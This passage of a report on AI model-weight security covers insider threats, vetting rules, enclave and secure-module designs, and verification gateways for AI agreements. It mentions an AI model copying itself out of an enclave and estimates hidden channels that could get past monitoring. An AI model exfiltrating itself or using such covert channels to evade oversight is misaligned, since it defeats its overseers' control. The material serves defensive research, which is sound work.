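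Anthropic repeated the exclusion in its risk report of August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, the ASL-3 protections are meant for criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of defending against them.

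The report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access, and lists of approved software. The published version withholds caveats on six of them. All ten concern software, accounts, devices or networks, and none addresses someone opening a server. Two-person approval stops a lone employee from getting the weights through the system, but it does not stop a technician from reading them in plaintext from the hardware.

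Contractors caused one of the incidents in the same report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a software access key. They used it for work outside their assignments, and for about two weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The case shows that people with limited, lawful access will sometimes look for more.

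### RAND's Level 3 controls

RAND designed its third security level partly to protect against insiders. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns that level into 262 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue of security measures. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. RAND expects that a developer could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

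RAND (2024) recommended that developers set up insider-threat programmes and reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. It considered both measures feasible within a year, although neither was widely in place at the time.

A developer that met all 262 controls might still be vulnerable to a skilled hardware engineer. RAND's 2024 example of an insider at this level was a senior researcher, not an attack specialist. If the new controls assume the same kind of insider, they are aimed more at someone who misuses an account than at someone who can alter a server's memory bus.

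The leading developers may not have reached even this level. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below it, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, made the same assessment under her own name. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that she considers restricting employees' access to sensitive information necessary and expects such measures to slow model development.

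### Personnel rules in the draft SL5 standard

In a March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose much stricter rules for developers defending against the most capable states. A developer would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
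| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form about the person's background | A nondisclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus verified interviews with the person and their referees | Acceptance of joint authorisation, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the job |

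The developer would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Monitoring would range from periodic criminal checks and account audits to intensive observation of how custodians use restricted systems. NIST's guidance, which the draft includes, also recommends checking personnel records for disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues, which often precede insider crimes, but warns that using these records could raise serious privacy concerns.

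Under the draft, only people at SenL-5 could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' staff and employees at SenL-4, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and everything they did would have to be logged. At least one SenL-5 custodian would have to take part in the joint approval of any operation on the weights. The draft calls for technical enforcement of this approval, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither approver has all of it. Such a mechanism cannot enforce the escort rule, which depends on the escort understanding the repair.

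The number of trusted people the rule requires would depend on how often the hardware needs maintenance. In the earlier example, a rack of 72 accelerators needed opening about every 25 days. A hall with 100 such racks would have about four openings a day, each with two authorised people in the room. A larger hall would need more people at the highest level, which works against the aim of trusting as few as possible. Leaving failed parts in place would reduce the number of openings, and so the number of people needed.

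Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, and their first open question is whether it is sufficient for SL5. Their disclosure form is modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. They call this kind of vetting inherently limited and give that as one reason for requiring joint authorisation. They mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements with the government, and new legal authority as alternatives.

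Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting a developer's techniques from highly capable states could require intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might need government support. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts. A tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth in importance. The agenda also includes vetting adapted for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but outside the top ten.

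### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in San Francisco on 29 January 2026. BakerHostetler's account of the case describes no physical tampering. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding moved more than 1,000 files from Google's internal systems to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI supercomputers, including its own AI chips, its GPU systems and the networks connecting them. While still at Google, he secretly joined one technology company in China and later founded another.

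Ding used his normal credentials and approved tools. Seals on every server and sensing meshes around every chip would have made no difference, because he never needed to open any hardware. Google eventually noticed unusual activity and reported it to the authorities. BakerHostetler compares the case with that of Xiaorong You, a chemist convicted of stealing formulas for drinks-can coatings worth about $120 million. She too had authorised access, and transferred files to personal storage accounts and external drives.

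Ding took know-how, not model weights. RAND considers know-how far harder to contain, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, while a developer can keep the weights in a few secure places. A thousand documents can also pass for ordinary office traffic, whereas a terabyte sent to a personal account may exceed a limit on outbound data. An employee might therefore be unable to take a well-guarded model's weights the same way. Still, the case shows that an insider with an easy route through software has no reason to tamper with hardware. As developers close those routes, the hardware becomes a relatively more attractive target.

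Public cases are weak evidence of how common hardware tampering is. They include only thefts that someone noticed and prosecutors pursued, and careful insiders tamper in ways that nobody notices. Suppose that insiders stole equally often through ordinary accounts and by tampering with hardware, but that half of the account thefts reached court and only 5% of the tampering thefts did. Public cases without tampering would then outnumber those with it ten to one, and two picked at random would both lack tampering about 83% of the time. The convictions of Ding and You fit that situation almost as well as one in which insiders never tamper with hardware.

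## Designs for holding model weights

Nobody knows how often skilled insiders tamper with hardware, so engineers planning for the most capable attackers assume someone will try. Three designs published in 2026 combine the protections described so far into complete systems for holding a model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose the Weight Enclave, an isolated group of machines inside a larger secure network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a whole facility that only runs trained models. Gekker and colleagues outline a secure weight module, a single device that stores the weights and performs all the arithmetic on them.

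| | Weight Enclave | Secure inference data centre | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed? | The list of signed programs, until someone tests and signs a new one | The software | The weights and a short list of operations |
| Where does plaintext exist? | Inside the accelerators | Inside the part of the facility that runs the model | Inside one device |
| What is sealed? | Accelerators, racks and rooms | The facility, apart from one-way links and a few physical deliveries | The whole device |
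| What happens on tampering? | The accelerator detects it and may erase its data | The design mainly keeps people and objects away from the hardware | The device erases its secrets |
| Who must still be trusted? | Weight custodians, code signers and chip makers | Designers, suppliers and a few staff on site | The device's maker and whoever manages its keys |
| Has anyone built it? | No, and suitable accelerators may not be ready in time | No, RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping | No, it is probably several years away |

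### The Weight Enclave

The enclave is inside a network with no outside connections. The enclave contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train the model, run it, adjust it or let researchers study its internals. Other work, including experiments that the models design, runs elsewhere on the network. Only tested and signed programs may enter the enclave, and nobody may write code interactively inside it.

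To protect itself from its own server, each accelerator must block the server's main processor from its memory before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting its results before restoring access. An attacker who controlled the server's operating system, or a device like the DPU in Eclypsium's attack, would then be able to read only ciphertext.

Accelerators also have to encrypt the links between them. According to VentureBeat, each processor in Nvidia's Rubin NVL72 rack can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the others. At that speed, a terabyte could pass a tap in about 0.3 seconds, so inspecting the cables could not replace encryption. This part of the design is closest to existing products, since Nvidia's Blackwell system already encrypts the links between its processors.

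Signed programs can still leak the weights if an attacker chooses the order in which they run. For example, one approved program might copy a block of memory and another might export its contents. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, a developer could merge many small steps into a few larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data alone or in combination. Merging the steps requires no help from the chip maker but may complicate the software.

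The draft standard extends tamper protection to every place where confidential data exists as plaintext, including the circuits that do the arithmetic. It also covers chip design and manufacturing, because a hidden circuit added there could bypass all later defences. Before accepting the accelerators, the buyer must test a sample to confirm that they block the server's access to protected memory and reject unsigned firmware.

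But the draft leaves the choice of tamper sensors and responses to each developer's risk assessment. It mentions erasure only as a possible response and sets no minimum time that an accelerator must withstand an attack. For intrusion alarms, it takes response times from US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Guards must respond within five minutes if material is in the open and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Running accelerators are more like material in the open, and five minutes is still too long if the attacker has already reached the plaintext.

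The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029. Chip makers must add the necessary features before they finalise a design, so the first version concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

Official US guidance is less demanding. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) starts from supercomputers, whose architecture shaped today's AI data centres. Supercomputing centres usually serve many users who bring their own programs, whereas a Weight Enclave rejects any program its owner has not approved. Advice that works for a shared supercomputer may therefore be too permissive for a model's weights.

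### A physical cap on outbound data

Encryption and tamper protection can fail without anyone noticing. As a last barrier, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware at the enclave's boundary to limit how many bits can leave each second. If the smallest copy worth stealing has S bits and the owner wants a theft to take at least T seconds, the limit is

r = S / T.

The limit of one terabyte per year is about 254 kilobits per second (8 × 10¹² bits over about 31.5 million seconds). The same limit applies to a spy's implant and to an AI model trying to copy itself out, which the draft also treats as a threat.

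The draft does not include a figure for the limit, and the right one depends on what a thief could use. At 254 kilobits per second, a copy compressed to a quarter of the size could be extracted in three months. Extending that to a year would require a limit of about 63 kilobits per second. The owner must also count every enclave that holds the same model, because four enclaves, each with a limit of 254 kilobits per second, could together leak the full terabyte in three months.

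The cap is practical only if the useful output is far smaller than the model. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it does not hold. The assumption is plausible for text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 152,000 takes about 17 bits, so a link of 254 kilobits per second could carry roughly 15,000 tokens per second, or 1.3 billion a day. That may be plenty for a developer whose models mainly do AI research inside the company, which is the main use the draft is written for.

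The capped link would be far too slow for a large public chatbot. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use a worst case of 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. The total is 400 million tokens per second, about 27,000 times what the cap allows. They also estimate that chat services add around 200 bytes of packaging to each token when they stream a reply. In that format, the capped link would carry only about 160 tokens per second.

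A developer can reduce outbound traffic by processing results inside the enclave. For example, the developer could delete a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or send out a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

The same cap hinders training one model across several sites. Two enclaves exchanging a terabyte every day would need 365 times the permitted rate. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so large transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. For links between other parts of the secure network, they require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, each certified to at least FIPS 140-3 level 3.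 Level 3 alone is weak protection against experts, but an attacker would have to defeat two unrelated products.

A network cap does not stop someone from removing the hardware. Carrying a one-terabyte drive to the door in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 gigabits per second, more than 50,000 times the cap. If the drive holds only ciphertext, the thief still needs the key. If the thief takes an accelerator with weights in its memory, the owner depends on the accelerator erasing them in time. The device that enforces the cap also needs tamper protection, because an attacker could replace it or run a cable around it.

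Radio signals can also bypass the cap. The draft requires shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every rack needs that much shielding.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's design for a secure inference data centre removes most network connections. It divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical optical diode has a light source but no detector at one end and a detector but no source at the other, so no software fault or stolen password can make data flow backwards.

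Users' requests could enter through one data diode and answers could leave through another. An attacker who sent malicious requests would then receive nothing back over the inbound link. One-way links are less convenient because ordinary network protocols wait for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. Without this confirmation, the sender has to repeat the data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to correct errors.

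A diode does not restrict what travels in the permitted direction, so the outbound link could carry weights as easily as answers. RAND therefore proposes formally verified protocols for data that moves between parts of the facility. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers, while testing checks only some cases.

The proof covers only the behavior that the specification describes. If the specification fixes the format of outgoing messages but not their timing, a malicious program could hide data in the pauses between them. A proof about a circuit's design also does not show that the factory built that circuit. Owners would still have to examine the hardware, as they would to find a hidden circuit like HAMLOCK's.

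Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, explain how engineers might arrive at such a design. Comer works at RAND, and the two gave the talk in March, before RAND published its report. They used a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which begins with the losses that the owner cannot accept and works back to the behaviour each part of the system must have. They treated the data centre as a factory, listed the steps in its process, and removed every step and feature it could do without. They made five main choices:

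- The service can tolerate delays and interruptions.
- The software is fixed and there is no networking.
- The system is custom-built for one purpose.
- Few physical items may enter.
- Few people work on site.

Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential. Removing features also means fewer people have a reason to open a server.

The restrictions limit who can use the design. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that it does not suit most services. Emergency response would be an awkward use if the service can be interrupted as often as the March talk allows. Because the software is fixed, the owner also cannot quickly repair a flaw discovered later. One-way links and the lack of an internet connection would make many flaws harder to exploit, but malicious requests could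 still reach the model's software.

According to RAND, proven technologies are enough to build such a data centre today. That may be true of the individual parts, but nobody has tested them together. A simple link is also easier to verify than an accelerator. Gekker and colleagues think formal verification is probably impractical for ordinary processors with billions of transistors, and RAND reserves it for the components that need the highest assurance. The rest of the design would have to limit the damage if an accelerator doesn't behave as intended.

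### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose shrinking the protected area to a single device, a secure weight module. Even the most advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would accept inputs, run the model and return outputs through a minimal interface. A simpler device might also be small enough to verify formally.

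The chip would divide its memory into a write-once store for the weights and a second area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways would let the arithmetic circuits use the weights without allowing any operation to copy them into the second area. A separate monitor would continuously check that the chip performed only valid operations and report a fault if it did not.

If a full reset clears a write-once store, the owner can erase the weights and load a new version. If the store is permanent, the owner needs new chips for every version and has the same erasure problem as with mask ROM.

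Model size is another difficulty. A one-terabyte model would need at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each. They would need fast encrypted links and a way to authenticate one another, which brings back some of the complexity that a single device was meant to avoid.

Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple circuits. A module for model weights would need the equivalent of a complete data-centre accelerator inside an enclosure that can dissipate its heat. Gekker and colleagues want tamper resistance beyond FIPS 140-3, which was not explicitly designed for attacks by states. Leading firms estimate that developing this tamper resistance would take 18 months to four years. Their estimate excludes the rest of the module, which includes the accelerator, the interface and a key management system. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the protection should slow the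 model by less than 10%.

The hardest problem may be that an attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can train a similar model on them, a technique known as distillation. Each answer reveals a little about how the model behaves. Decades of cryptography research support the claim that a signature from a hardware security module reveals nothing that helps an attacker find the key, but no comparable research exists for AI models.

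A narrower interface would slow distillation. For each token, a model calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Returning all 152,000 probabilities at 16 bits each would take about 2.4 million bits, compared with 17 for the chosen token alone. Gekker and colleagues also suggest withholding the model's reasoning, adding carefully measured noise to the outputs, and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. They still regard distillation as an open problem for many uses. An attacker could therefore gradually build an approximate copy of the weights even if the module never released them.

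The experts consulted rated the module's importance highly, but it scored only 0.03 on a scale that divides importance by the effort required and the number of existing projects. A shared library of security advice and training materials scored 2.29. The scores come from small groups, and the count of existing projects would not include secret government or company work. Even so, the scores suggest that a developer should not postpone easier measures while waiting for the module.

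### FlexHEG and agreements between rivals

The designs so far help an owner protect weights from other people. Under an international agreement on AI, however, the party that might cheat owns the data centre and has unlimited access to the hardware. The other parties need evidence that it is complying.

Petrie and Aarne designed a system for this problem called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which combines a chip-monitoring processor with an enclosure. The processor could, for example, count the calculations in a training run. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor, which can block forbidden work without relying on the chip itself. A set number of approved parties would have to authorise any change to the rules.

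They consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, but for guarantees about the future they want tampering to disable the chip permanently. Suppose a country wants to show that it did not train a forbidden model last year. Intact enclosures support its records, and if any are damaged, the other countries know the records may be false. A promise not to train such a model next year is harder to secure, because the country could openly break the enclosures and remove the guarantee processors. The other countries would know, but the chips would still work. If opening an enclosure destroyed the chip inside, the country would lose that computing power when it broke the promise.

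This threat of destruction makes false alarms expensive. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years on average, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose 10,000 a year, which would strain even a committed government. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept extra costs of 1% or 2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with strong support from their leaders.

The guarantee processor needs its own protected memory to retain keys, rules and usage records when power is lost. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats this as a research task and suggests putting ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure, with a filtered power supply to prevent fault injection. Flash might suit a usage counter but is riskier for a key that the device must erase completely.

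Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add such controls to AI chips:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | The best security and access to data | The chip maker must cooperate, and existing chips cannot use it |
| Attach new hardware to existing chips | Faster, with less help from the chip maker | An attacker can separate it from the chip more easily |
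| Change the firmware | Quick, and only signed versions will run | It relies on the chip's existing physical security, which power disturbances may defeat |
| Run software on the server's main processor | The quickest and simplest for outside parties | It relies on confidential computing |

FlexHEG was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Estimates in the FlexHEG report make this unlikely for built-in hardware. Changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and replacing older chips in frontier AI development another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chip makers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the built-in version would have become dominant between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. An agreement before then would have to use added hardware, firmware or software, which would give weaker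 protection against a determined owner.

### Evidence on the model of nuclear safeguards

Cankaya and colleagues suggest that governments might model future AI agreements on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or on START, the US–Russian arms reduction treaty. Such treaties depend heavily on evidence. An IAEA inspector's seal can reveal that a state has removed nuclear material, so that other governments can respond, but it cannot prevent the removal. An AI agreement on this model would not need a device that can disable another country's computers, so governments may find it much easier to accept than FlexHEG's permanent shutdown.

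*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system for verifying the computations an AI data centre runs. The data centre's operator commits to records of its work in advance, typically by handing over their hashes, so that it cannot alter them later. Inspectors choose records at random, and several different kinds of trusted computer repeat the calculations to check that the results match. The records can link each calculation to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran. The system also isolates the data centre from outside networks, monitors it physically and accounts for the use of its computing resources.

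MIRI would prefer zero-knowledge proofs only if the technique matures. Such a proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it.

Evidence also has to arrive in time. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors discover it after 30, other governments have 60 days to intervene before the model is finished. After that, even if the owner promises to delete the model, nobody can prove that no copy remains, as with stolen weights.

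Random sampling works better against violations of training rules than against theft. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a violator would have to tamper with many devices or hide a large facility.

### Optical splitters instead of trusted chips

Rivals may not trust the equipment that collects the evidence. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique that could assure one country that a highly capable rival had not altered a chip during design or manufacture. They propose using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in one fibre between two others, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. A splitter runs no software, so inspectors can check it by measuring the light that enters and leaves.

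The splitters form part of a gateway through which all the data centre's external traffic must pass. For data leaving the site, the gateway works as follows:

1. Each side's device commits to a random number before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. The gateway uses the combined numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's header that the sender could otherwise use for hidden messages.
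3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
4. A processor controlled by the inspectors computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends them only those hashes.
5. The splitters give each side a copy of the traffic it needs to check. The operator can confirm that nothing except hashes reaches the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator did not alter the hashes.

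The operator stores the original data. Inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a separate verification facility, which checks whether the declared model would have produced it. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of its records.

Some hidden channels would remain. The table gives their worst-case estimates, with the time each channel would need to carry one terabyte:

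| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among outputs that the replay check accepts | About 40 megabits per second | Under three days |
| Varying the number of packets in each 10-millisecond period on a 100-gigabit link | About 19 bits per period | About 130 years |
| Faking hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | Millions of years |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry much more data, but the gateway can prevent this by imposing a standard order.

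The first channel in the table exists because repeating a model's calculation does not always give the same result. Tiny rounding differences can change which token the model outputs, so the check has to tolerate some variation. A dishonest operator could use this tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits in each token. At 400 million tokens per second, that comes to 40 megabits per second, nearly 160 times the 254-kilobit cap. Bringing the channel below the cap at full output would require reducing the tolerance to about 0.0006 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because software can already make some models give identical results on identical hardware, and DeepSeek has published code that does so for a large commercial model.

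Nobody has built the gateway. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a data centre's external links often run at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing equipment that performs similar filtering at full speed, and expect a demonstration to take a small engineering team a few months. The gateway does not limit hidden messages in incoming data, and it cannot prevent a forbidden calculation whose results stay inside.

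The design also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. The operator controls the building and could try to send data by radio, through the power lines or by changing the temperature of equipment. Closing those routes requires physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

The verification facility also puts the weights at risk, because it must decrypt and run a copy of the model to repeat the model's answers. Tamper evidence may be enough for the gateway, which gives inspectors only hashes, but the facility needs tamper prevention as strong as the data centre's.
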